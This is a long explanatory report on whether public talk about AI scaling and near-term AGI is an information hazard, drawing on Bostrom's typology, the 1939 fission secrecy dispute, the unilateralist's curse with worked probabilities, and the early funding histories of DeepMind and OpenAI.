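# Information hazard norms for discussing AI scaling and how near AGI is

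## What could be dangerous about saying that scaling works or that AGI is near

Information hazard norms for AI are the customs, and in a few organisations the written rules, that people worried about advanced AI use to decide what to keep to themselves. The disputed remarks are often ordinary, such as that language models improve when developers make them larger, or that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, may be only a few years away. For about fifteen years, researchers, bloggers and employees of AI companies have disagreed over whether saying such things in public helps those racing to build AGI. Most of them assume that AGI could do catastrophic harm if it arrives before anyone knows how to make it safe, so hastening it would be bad. Much of the argument has taken place on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning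 and AI risk, and on the related Effective Altruism Forum.

### Training and scaling

A language model is a program that estimates how a text continues, one word or piece of a word at a time. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. To train the model, engineers run it over an enormous body of text from books, websites and computer code. At each point the model predicts the next word, and an automatic procedure compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve it. Some grasp of chemistry helps in predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook, so after enough of these adjustments the model has learned a good deal that nobody set out to teach it. Developers usually train it further on sample answers and feedback so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text.

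Scaling means using more parameters, text, and compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run a model) while keeping the model's design largely the same. Researchers found that a model's error at guessing words falls smoothly as these quantities grow, and they fit formulas called scaling laws to the trend. Researchers can't tell from a lower error which new skills will appear or when, and people have disagreed for years over how far the trend will continue. Those who accept the scaling hypothesis think that making simple neural networks (programs with adjustable parameters) much larger, with more data and compute, is enough or nearly enough to reach general intelligence.

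If scaling works, a rich enough organisation can build AGI mostly by buying chips, electricity and data, without waiting for a scientific breakthrough. Convincing an investor of this may help AGI developers more than giving them a clever algorithm.

### Information hazards

The term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines it as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". If the scaling hypothesis is false, a blogger who promotes it may still influence where a great deal of money goes, but any harm would come from an error, and Bostrom left errors out of his survey.

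He sorted hazards partly by the form in which information travels, and four of his six forms are relevant to AI. A data hazard is a risk from spreading specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear bomb. The closest equivalents in AI are the trained parameters of a powerful model and the code and settings of a successful training run.

An idea hazard is a general idea that can be dangerous even without technical details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, from which a developer with the right skills can work out the rest. He added that just showing something is possible can make others more likely to copy it. A company that demonstrates a large, simply designed model writing working software releases such an idea, even if it keeps the model's code secret.

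Drawing attention to published facts can create an attention hazard. Bostrom reasoned that an adversary must search among countless avenues, so pointing out the potent ones saves much of the work. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects meant to benefit the long-term future, cited the poisoning of Tylenol capsules as a case in its summary of the forum literature on such hazards. The crime had long been feasible but multiplied once it received publicity. In AI, the counterpart might be an essay that picks one neglected paper out of thousands and explains why its result implies that a far larger model would be far more capable. A reader with a budget would learn from the essay where to spend it, even though every fact in it was already public.

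A signalling hazard comes from what a remark reveals about the speaker. Bostrom observed that some topics attract cranks, and that serious academics avoid those topics for fear of looking like cranks themselves. A machine-learning researcher who predicts AGI within ten years may run that risk. If enough able people avoid the subject to protect their reputations, the public is harmed, because the subject goes unstudied or is left to people with less to lose.

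Keeping quiet can itself reveal information. Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it will infer that the hidden idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Rivals can draw the same inference when a laboratory abruptly stops publishing on one topic. It is hard to estimate how often this happens from the famous failures because, according to Nonlinear's notes, successful suppression leaves no trace.

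Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, and that people who want to reduce one can invest less in discovering the information or choose a more careful format for it. He also noted that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He ended the paper by describing two attitudes without choosing between them. One would steer research away from some areas of knowledge, and the other would defend free inquiry almost without exception. His argument for the second also appealed to an information hazard: norms of truthful reporting are fragile, and convenient exceptions may wear them away.

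### Infohazard and exfohazard

Forum writers shortened Bostrom's phrase to "infohazard", and the short word picked up a second meaning. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, objected to using one word for both. Yudkowsky is a founder of LessWrong and of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe. He imagined a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials. Knowing it would not hurt the average person and might even profit them, but society would rather nobody knew it than everybody did. By contrast, someone halfway through a novel would pay a little not to hear a spoiler. Yudkowsky wanted to reserve "infohazard" for information that people would rather not learn themselves, because the word had taken on "strange and mystical connotations" that he did not want attached to ordinary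 dangerous knowledge.

That left the household bomb without a name. Yudkowsky at first preferred the suggestions "malinfo" and "sociohazard". Then a reader proposed "outfohazard", a pun on the "in" of "info", and Yudkowsky found that his mind kept changing it to "exfohazard", which he adopted in July 2022. Only some people took up the word. One later commenter had never seen it and thought that Bostrom and the people who work on biological defence should keep "infohazard" in its broad sense, while another used "exfohazard" all the time. Writers on AI therefore use both words for the same thing, and Bostrom's definition covers both kinds of harm.

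The distinction matters in practice because readers who want to avoid a spoiler will help keep it hidden, whereas nobody wants protection from a technique that would halve their computing bill. A rule of silence about such techniques must therefore bind people who would gain by hearing or sharing them. It also requires more trust from outsiders, who cannot inspect the secret and have only the keeper's word that it is dangerous. News that AGI is near does not fit neatly into either category, since it can distress the person who hears it and may also help a rival company raise money.

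### Four things a speaker might reveal

Much confusion in this dispute comes from treating all talk about AI progress as if it were the same. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argued that different kinds of openness have different consequences, and he assessed openness about code and science separately from openness about capabilities and expected timelines. Four kinds of disclosure about scaling and AGI need separate treatment.

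The claim that large models keep improving as they grow is most useful to people who control budgets. A team that can already train a medium-sized model may lack only permission to spend a hundred times as much, and it can use the claim to argue for that permission. Safety researchers can also use the claim to judge which kind of system to study, and a government can infer from it that very large chip purchases are worth monitoring.

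Knowledge of how to train such models efficiently is useful to far fewer people. It includes the right proportion of data to model size, the tricks that keep a long training run from failing, and the code. Competitors can use it directly to build better or cheaper models, but hardly anyone outside the industry can use it except academics who train models to study them. The main strategic objection to sharing it, from Bostrom's openness paper, is that if every developer has the same algorithms, only compute and data still separate them, and more of them end up close to the front.

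Information about how capable current systems are includes test results and descriptions of strengths and failures. Legislators can use it to decide whether a rule is urgent, and security staff can use it to decide how carefully to guard a model against theft. AI developers can use it too. A company that had underestimated a rival's model may invest more, and engineers can use a good account of where a system fails as a list of things to fix.

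Forecasts of when AGI might arrive can't be checked when they are made, but funders of safety research need them to choose between a ten-year programme and something usable in two years, and governments need them to plan. Bostrom thought that a clear view of capabilities and timelines would help a state see when it must step in to keep control of the technology, which might make it more likely to nationalise the leading projects. But a short forecast might also lead a head of state or an investor who had thought AGI was remote to join the race. Bostrom concluded that this kind of openness has a mixed effect.

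A careful speaker can in principle disclose one of the four and withhold the rest, but in practice disclosing one tends to reveal others. A striking demonstration of what a model can do is also evidence that its size was worth paying for, and when critics press a forecaster for reasons, he may have to explain which trends he is extrapolating.

### The case for silence and the case for speaking

People who favour silence argue that safety research is at a disadvantage. In *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, Leake (2024) argues that building a superintelligence that does what its makers intend is harder than building just any superintelligence, and that far more people, with far more money, work on the easier problem. On this view, information that helps everyone equally shortens the time available for safety. Bostrom (2017) makes a related argument that safety work is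 likely to be fairly open anyway, so it gains less from extra openness than other AI research does.

He also pointed to the effect of a tight race. If a control method takes six months to build and test after the rest of a powerful system is complete, a developer with a long lead has time to do that work. A developer with close rivals who stops for that long may lose the lead to someone less careful, and the more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

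This reasoning is strongest against publishing training methods. It applies to just saying "AGI may be close" only if believing this draws money and talent into AI, which needs evidence from how investors and engineers behave. Bostrom himself expected marginal increases in openness to have at most a modest effect on the speed of AI development, and gave more weight to how close the race would be. He also pointed out that those who put people now alive ahead of future generations may welcome superintelligence arriving earlier, since nearly one per cent of humanity dies each year and it might reduce that.

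People who favour speaking openly argue that silence keeps information from the wrong people, because developers learn what their models can do by using them, while everyone else depends on what is published. Paul Christiano, who helped start ARC Evals, a team that tests whether models could pose catastrophic risks, made this argument about existing systems in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He argued that developers who underestimate their own systems will take too few precautions, that evidence of dangerous abilities drives governments' response, and that most of the risk over the next few years would come from humanity being taken by surprise. Nonlinear's summary lists another drawback of secrecy, which is that researchers are slow to enter a field that looks empty or underfunded.

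Christiano estimated that the benefits of sharing test results and qualitative descriptions of models are five to ten times the harm from the acceleration it might cause, though he called the figure a wild guess. The estimate also covers small design improvements that are hard to separate from this information, but not training recipes.

The weak point of the argument is that publication informs investors and would-be founders as well as legislators. Christiano accepted that some would invest more, but replied that enthusiasts were already pushing hard enough to run short of chips and trained staff, so further excitement would add less and less. He also argued that early spending uses up easy gains that would otherwise come later, when time matters more. His reply depends on conditions in 2023. When only a handful of people were trying to build AGI, convincing one more investor could have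 made a large difference, so the same statement about scaling could have been riskier.

The harm that matters is therefore marginal harm, which is the harm a disclosure adds to what would have happened anyway. The guidance that Nonlinear collected recommends asking first how large an effect the information could have, and then how many others already have it or soon will. The same notes warn that a fact familiar to specialists, or one that anyone could in theory look up, may still be unknown to most of the people who would act on it. They also favour caution because information that is withheld now can still be published later, whereas publication can't be undone. Because any member of a group can publish alone, the decision tends to fall to whoever is most optimistic about the results, a problem that philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

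## When one person should break a silence: the nuclear precedent and the unilateralist's curse

In 1939 a few physicists had to decide, without government instruction, whether to publish results that might lead to an atomic bomb. They disagreed about how much was already public and whether rivals would publish anyway. One laboratory's refusal to withhold its results settled the matter for all of them. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart reconstructed the episode from letters, cables and interviews.

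### The fission secret of 1939 and 1940

At the end of 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany found that a uranium nucleus can split when hit by a neutron, an uncharged particle present in atomic nuclei. This splitting, called fission, releases energy. If it also released two or more neutrons, they could split other nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. Nobody yet knew whether fission released enough neutrons to do this.

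Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been looking for a nuclear chain reaction since 1933. He patented the general idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that scientists in a few friendly countries should share dangerous results only with one another. British physicists found the idea of secrecy alien. They also thought his proposed reaction would not work, and they were right, because he was not yet thinking of fission. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Katja Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that people in 1934 had some reason to take Szilard for a crank, and that a visionary may just be a crank who later turns out to be correct.

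After the discovery of fission, Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on neutrons quiet. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about ten per cent, and that their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Fermi thought the cautious course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would work and take precautions.

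Szilard also learned by accident of a telegram from Paris that described the French physicist Frédéric Joliot's experiments as secret. He concluded that Joliot was studying fission. Weart thinks that Szilard misread the telegram, whose real subject is unclear, but the French were indeed working on fission by then, so the mention of secrecy had pointed a rival to the right laboratory. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that a cable might follow asking him not to publish.

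By mid-March the French team and the Columbia physicists had each found that fission releases neutrons. German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia just as the Columbia group finished its papers, and Szilard and Edward Teller, another refugee physicist, pressed Fermi to hold them back. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and had the *Physical Review* delay printing. Then they learned that Joliot's team had reported neutrons from fission in *Nature*. Fermi thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction could sustain itself. He argued that if the Americans stayed silent, Joliot would have to do the same, because otherwise they could read his results while withholding their own.

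Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists keep submitting papers to journals, to record the date of each discovery and who made it, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and the editor of the *Physical Review* backed the plan. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion and that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he agreed to go along.

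Joliot did not agree to withhold publication. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he and his colleagues, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, doubted that everyone would keep a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, the French might also lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. The secret also seemed to be leaking in America, because a news service had wrongly reported that a Washington laboratory had already seen the neutrons the French had just announced. In early April Joliot cabled that he favored publishing.

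Columbia then released its papers too. George Pegram, who headed the physics department there, judged secrecy hopeless. By Szilard's account, this was partly because Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois already knew the results. Pegram took this as a sign that the secret was out, but the physicist had learned the results from Szilard and was keeping his promise not to share them.

On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. Weart concludes that it set off officially supported research on nuclear energy in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union. Grace also wrote a study of Szilard for MIRI, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) gives her conclusions, with a warning that nobody had separately vetted them. One is that the French publication caused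 several powers to start weapons programmes. Weart's narrower claim is safer, since the discovery of fission was public before the quarrel began. The French believed that scientists everywhere were working on the question, but Weart found that only the Columbia group was running a similar experiment. An agreement between the two laboratories might therefore have kept the number secret for a while.

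After war broke out that September, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while those in the United States carried on. Szilard withheld a long paper on how to build a reactor, though he also threatened to publish it unless the American government took up the work. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them, and they found that carbon absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, but Pegram came to agree with Szilard, and Fermi did not publish. German scientists measured carbon later that year, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, of which they never got enough.

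Weart thinks that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. MIRI is more guarded, writing that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that the project ended up so far behind the American one, for unrelated reasons, that the delay may have made little difference.

One leak came from ignorance rather than disagreement. Louis Turner of Princeton worked out that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, now called plutonium, and Szilard persuaded him to hold his paper back. A few weeks later, in June 1940, two Berkeley physicists published the first step of that process because they had not connected their work with fission. Nobody can warn every such researcher without spreading the secret. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, persuade journal editors to send him papers on fission. His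 committee cleared the harmless ones for publication and held the others, promising later publication and credit. A Berkeley team discovered plutonium that December, but the details were not published until after the war, as Jeremy Bernstein notes in *Secrets*.

### Wiener's argument and its use for AI

After the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, everyone knew that an atomic bomb works. The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that this was the most valuable atomic secret. He thought that a scientist who knows a problem has a solution approaches it with a different attitude and is already about halfway there. "Halfway" is a figure of speech, not a measurement, but certainty would help because nobody would waste years wondering whether the goal is impossible.

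The American project gives him some support. Wellerstein told Grace that by 1941 the Americans had concluded that reactors were probably feasible but that bombs were too difficult to be worth the effort. A British committee decided that a bomb might not be very hard for the United States to build. A British emissary convinced Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, and Bush took over the fission work and sped it up. Learning that a bomb could be built changed the American project more than Einstein's letter to Roosevelt had.

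But Bush himself told President Truman in September 1945 that the secret lay mainly in how the bombs were built and in "the manufacturing processes". He had reason to think so, since the project had cost about $2 billion, five times his 1942 estimate. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a government deciding whether to start needs to know that a bomb is possible, and engineers who have started need the details. Even an account cut for security can help them. The US government cut the Smyth Report, its published history of the project, and the report barely mentioned plutonium chemistry. *A tale of openness and secrecy*, in Physics Today, recounts how physicists in Pennsylvania used the report as a starting point and worked out the sensitive parts.

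People apply Wiener's argument to scaling because the scaling hypothesis is a claim about what is possible. In the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which draws on Wiener's passage, Gwern writes that the hypothesis's believers see the benefits of scale as "the secret of AGI". If they are right, a company that shows a plain design improving with size reveals the more valuable part of what it knows, because rivals then know that the engineering is worth paying for.

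The nuclear comparison is weak in several places. An explosion proves that a bomb can work, but a language model that improves with size shows only that the latest increase helped, and a sceptic can still deny that further increases will lead to AGI. Gwern thought in 2020 that the scaling hypothesis was so unpopular that few organisations would change their research because of GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model. So a claim about scaling may do little harm while few people believe it, but much more once a wealthy organisation is undecided.

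Szilard also wanted his own side to have the bomb before Germany did. While asking physicists to stay silent, he sought Washington's support and helped Einstein warn Roosevelt. Many people who want silence about scaling fear AGI no matter who builds it, so they have no friendly project to speed up in secret. The fission physicists also had two advantages that AI researchers lack. Nearly every important American physics paper went through one editor's office, and the war overcame most scientists' dislike of censorship. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Toby Ord (2022), an Oxford philosopher who wrote a history of the bomb for people thinking about other powerful technologies, advises treating it as the account of another traveller's journey "in a nearby land", not as a map.

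### How the curse works

Szilard's pact would have failed if any one laboratory had refused to join. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when any member of a group can act alone, the group will act too often, even if every member means well.

The argument for the unilateralist's curse starts from a known problem with auctions, the winner's curse. The bidder with the highest estimate of an item's value wins it, and if the estimates are right on average, he has probably overpaid. Stuart Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) considers the losing bidders, who may include everyone in the world with an interest in the item, and who thought it worth less than the winner paid. Whoever publishes a secret that others have kept is in a similar position to the winner.

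Suppose that *N* people each hold a piece of information and can publish it alone. Publication has a true value to the world, *V*\*, which is negative if it would do more harm than good. Nobody knows *V*\*. Each person forms an estimate equal to *V*\* plus a random error, independent of everyone else's error, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is no larger than *x*. If publication is harmful, a person publishes by mistake only when his error is larger than −*V*\*, which happens with probability

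*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*).

All *N* people stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one of them publishes is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

This report's own calculation uses the paper's assumptions. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone has a 16 per cent chance of publishing. The chance that at least one person publishes is 58 per cent with five people and 82 per cent with ten. The chance rises even though no individual is more reckless, because with more people making estimates, it is more likely that someone's is badly wrong in the optimistic direction.

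To bring the ten's chance of harmful publication back to 16 per cent, each could publish only when his estimate was above about +1.1. This higher bar would keep very little good information hidden. If the true value were +1, at least one of the ten would still publish more than 99 per cent of the time. But the higher bar works only if everyone adopts it. If one person vows never to publish and the other nine go on as before, the chance of harmful publication falls only from 82 to 79 per cent. The French physicists' doubt that others would keep the pact was therefore a serious reason for not joining it.

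Bostrom and colleagues stress that nobody in their model is selfish or biased towards acting. They contrast their result with Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that the average judgment of a large group tends to be more accurate than that of a small one. The highest estimate, however, moves further above the truth as the group grows, and when anyone can publish, the decision depends on the highest estimate. Real groups may well do worse than the model. Joliot's team had credit and funding at stake, which gave them reasons to publish that had nothing to do with the good of the world.

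### Remedies

Under the paper's principle of conformity, anyone who is acting for the common good and could act alone should become less likely to act, until the group as a whole would be expected to act neither too often nor too rarely. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may settle the disagreement, but it takes time, and the people concerned may not know who the others are. When the dispute is over dangerous information, discussing it can also spread it.

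A person can also correct his own estimate, as experienced bidders do when they bid less than they think an item is worth. He asks what the information would be worth if he were the most optimistic person in the group, and acts on that lower figure. In the paper's example, where an initiative is equally likely to be good or bad, the best minimum estimate for acting rises from zero for one person to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. The method usually requires him to know or estimate how many others are deciding. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this correction, because human minds have far less computing power than the ideal reasoner it assumes and because real benefits and harms are hard to put on one scale.

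A person can also keep his opinion and let the group decide, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought". Bohr did roughly this in 1939, and so did Fermi when he accepted the majority's wish. The group might decide by following existing laws or customs, or by voting. They cite the American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to pause research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where the researchers settled on guidelines. Some AI researchers have since asked outside reviewers to play a similar role. If no vote is possible, a person can still defer to the group by acting only if he thinks a majority would approve.

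It is not obvious who should have a vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that counting only the people able to act may skew the result, because some who thought an initiative harmful will have stopped working towards it. A poll of people able to publish a new way of training large models would have this problem, since researchers who think such work dangerous are less likely to be doing it. Bostrom and colleagues also mention a case where millions of people will bear the consequences but can't take the action themselves. But they see a reason to exclude anyone who intends to go ahead whatever the result.

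### Where the remedies fail

How well the remedies work depends on whether people make separate mistakes or the same one. Ten people who took their view from one essay are closer to one independent judge than to ten. If their errors are identical, the chance that harmful information gets out stays at 16 per cent, and the higher bar of +1.1 does harm, because information with a true value of +1 would come out only 45 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent with the bar at zero. Anyone correcting for the curse has to estimate the number of independent judgments, which may be far smaller than the number of people.

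Members of a group can also share a bias. The table shows the chance that information gets out when five people judge it under three different rules, again calculated by the author. Each person makes an independent error, as before, and in two of the rows everyone's estimate is also off by 1 in the same direction.

| Information and judges | Any one may publish | Majority decides | Any one may block |
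|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (−1), no shared bias | 58% | 3% | under 1% |
| Harmful (−1), all too optimistic | 97% | 50% | 3% |
| Useful (+1), no shared bias | over 99% | 97% | 42% |
| Useful (+1), all too pessimistic | 97% | 50% | 3% |

Majority voting does very well when voters have no shared bias, as Bostrom and colleagues also found, but it is no better than a coin toss when everyone has the same bias. If a group has come to overrate the danger of speaking, useful information will probably get out only if individuals are free to ignore the group, which is the situation the paper set out to remedy. Bostrom and colleagues accept that voting reduces bias only to the extent that people's biases are independent. A forum where most members have read the same arguments for silence can't rule out a shared bias by polling its members, and neither can a laboratory whose staff all joined to build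 the technology in question.

The right-hand column shows the opposite case, in which publication needs everybody's consent. The most pessimistic person then decides, and five well-meaning people with no shared bias will suppress information worth publishing 58 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give the United Nations Security Council veto as an example. A safety group that lets any one of five such reviewers stop a paper is well protected against harmful releases but also blocks more than half of the useful ones.

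Imagining a vote would not have helped Joliot much. Most of the physicists whom Szilard's friends approached had agreed to keep silent, but Joliot could not know that. Fermi had written to him in February without mentioning secrecy, and scientific tradition favoured publication, so he could reasonably have guessed that the majority was on his side. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have made the secrecy plan seem more plausible to the French.

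Bostrom and colleagues admit that the world might not have been better off if everyone in the past had followed the principle of conformity, since much progress came from people whose contemporaries disapproved of them. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably thought he should not. The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this admission. Bostrom and colleagues suggest, in defense of the principle, that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that earlier scholars may have been so deferential that a little recklessness helped. They think modern science, which gives prizes for being first, is less deferential. By this reasoning, researchers in a field that already punishes dissent would have less reason to conform.

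Publication is also hard to undo. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is milder when people can reverse a mistake, so it matters more for speech than for most other acts. People often excuse speaking by saying that somebody else is about to. Under the guidance that Nonlinear collected, this excuse holds only in the rare cases when a person knows that disclosure is imminent, not merely possible. By that standard, Joliot published too soon in April 1939, because the only other group with comparable results had told him it was holding its papers back.

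Silence can also become hard to undo. Wellerstein told Grace that the physicists who began censoring themselves thought it would be temporary, and that even military planners expected most of the secrecy to end soon after the war. Control passed from individual scientists to journals, then to civilian officials, and by 1943 to the army. The government maintained the secrecy long after the war.

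## Early warnings that attracted builders, and MIRI's decision to stop publishing, 2010 to 2018

The people who first warned about powerful AI wanted as many able people as possible to hear their argument that machines might one day outthink people and that this could end badly. Unlike the fission physicists, they had no measurements to withhold. Some of those who heard the argument accepted that AGI was possible and would matter enormously, decided that they had better help make it, and went on to found or fund companies that are now trying to build it.

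### The Singularity Summit and DeepMind

MIRI itself set out to build AI. Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Futurists use "the Singularity" to mean a point at which AI improves itself so fast that people lose control of events, and Yudkowsky at first wanted to bring it closer. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he realised over the next few years that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

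From 2006 to 2012 the institute held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. Peter Thiel, a Silicon Valley billionaire, gave money to both the institute and the conference for his own reasons. In a talk at the 2009 summit he said he worried more about the Singularity taking too long to arrive than about a robot uprising. He thought the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline.

In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a video-game designer who had turned to neuroscience, spoke at the summit about building AGI by imitating how the brain processes information. The name of his company, DeepMind, first appeared in public in the corner of his opening slide. Hal Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* (2019) that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation and used the lecture as a pretext to get a minute with Thiel. DeepMind later raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from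 Thiel.

Accounts of the introduction differ. Hassabis recalled, in a New York Times account repeated by Business Insider, that he won Thiel over by talking about chess at a party in Thiel's house. Thiel met him and his co-founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the next day. Yudkowsky has no part in that version. In *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, as summarised by the blogger millicosm in *Book Review*, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the summit, and Yudkowsky introduced the pair to Thiel. Keach Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, also credits Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind reach Thiel, and with inspiring one of its founders.

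These versions are compatible, since Yudkowsky may have got Hassabis access to Thiel and chess may have kept Thiel's attention. But they seem to rest largely on what people remembered years later. Most of Hodson's 25 sources were anonymous, and Hassabis refused to talk to him.

Hodson traces Hassabis's ambition in AI to 1997, when Hassabis told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day write a program to beat the best human Go player. A Cambridge Go organiser who knew him around then remembered that he already had a plan for what he must do before he could enter the field properly. Hassabis therefore didn't need a conference to interest him in AI. Mallaby writes, in a passage quoted by the LessWrong essay *Book review*, that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd".

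The summit may have made a difference to DeepMind's funding. According to *Book review*, Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else believed in AGI, and by late 2012 he would not invest more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. So other investors were probably scarce in 2010 and easier to find soon afterwards. By January 2014, when Google bought DeepMind for $600 million, Facebook had offered more. The summit plausibly brought DeepMind forward by a few years, but it seems less likely that Hassabis would never have started the company without it.

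Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety work, also invested in DeepMind, but his fund joined only later rounds and ended up with about one per cent. He explained this in the forum exchange *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, because he is sometimes named with Thiel as an original backer.

Hassabis does not learn a technique at the summit in any of these accounts. He gained an introduction there, which a rule against publishing research would not have prevented, though a rule against holding conferences for rich people excited about AGI might have.

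### The emails behind OpenAI

In 2012 Hassabis, who was building AI at DeepMind, visited Elon Musk's rocket factory. Musk explained that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats, according to *The control key* (2023), a TIME article. Musk invested in DeepMind and boasted about it to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, which may have helped prompt Google to buy the company. Musk had tried to buy it himself, and he turned against Hassabis after losing to Google.

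On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he described the project's mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it to empower individuals, with safety as a "first-class requirement". The technology would be used for the good of the world, and when it was not obvious how to do that, five people, including Musk, Altman and Bill Gates, would decide. Altman also advised waiting to release a letter about regulation until the project was under way. Musk replied "Agree on all", and OpenAI launched that December.

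These emails are better evidence than the stories about Thiel's party, because the people involved wrote them at the time. The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk* reported that they became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman. The LessWrong post *OpenAI email archives* collects them with messages that OpenAI released in 2024. Its compiler transcribed them with AI, then checked each one and found one altered typo and one missing email.

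Even so, the email is weak evidence of Altman's motives, because he wrote it to win Musk over. He wanted Musk's time, his public support and, before long, his money. Musk feared AI and resented Google's lead in it, so Altman had good reason to present a new laboratory as a defence against Google.

Altman's reasoning in that first email starts from an idea that people warning about AI had spread, that it would be powerful enough for someone to want to stop it. He added that nobody could stop it and that Google was the wrong company to build it first, and he concluded that he and Musk should build it. Anyone who accepts the danger but doubts that AI can be stopped can reach the same conclusion, and a more frightening warning makes that conclusion more urgent.

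It is less clear whose warnings reached him. A commenter on the email collection says that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, and that both met Bostrom in 2015. None of the founding emails from that year mentions Yudkowsky or MIRI.

Musk has said that OpenAI exists because Page did not take AI safety seriously enough. *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), describes a quarrel between the two at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. It reports that Page called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital forms of life, and that Musk later described the insult as "the last straw". But Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan in June, so either the quarrel was not the origin of OpenAI or it took place earlier. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates it to 2013.

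Readers of the emails have argued over whether a calmer conversation between Musk and Page would have prevented OpenAI. One thinks it might have, since the company needed Musk's support and he gave it out of fear of Page. Another replies that people like Musk want to do the most important thing themselves, and that he would have found some other fault with whoever was ahead. The dates slightly support the second reader, because the plan was Altman's and did not depend on a quarrel at a party, but they don't show whether Altman would have found the money elsewhere.

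Mallaby also describes a case in which a rival used information shared for the sake of safety. Hassabis invited Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX. They listened to DeepMind's plans and then, in Mallaby's telling, used what they had heard to "double-cross him" by helping to start OpenAI. The passage describes Hassabis's anger, and Musk and Hoffman might tell it differently. If Mallaby's account is right, the harm came from a private briefing to two people who had money and thought they could do better.

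### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

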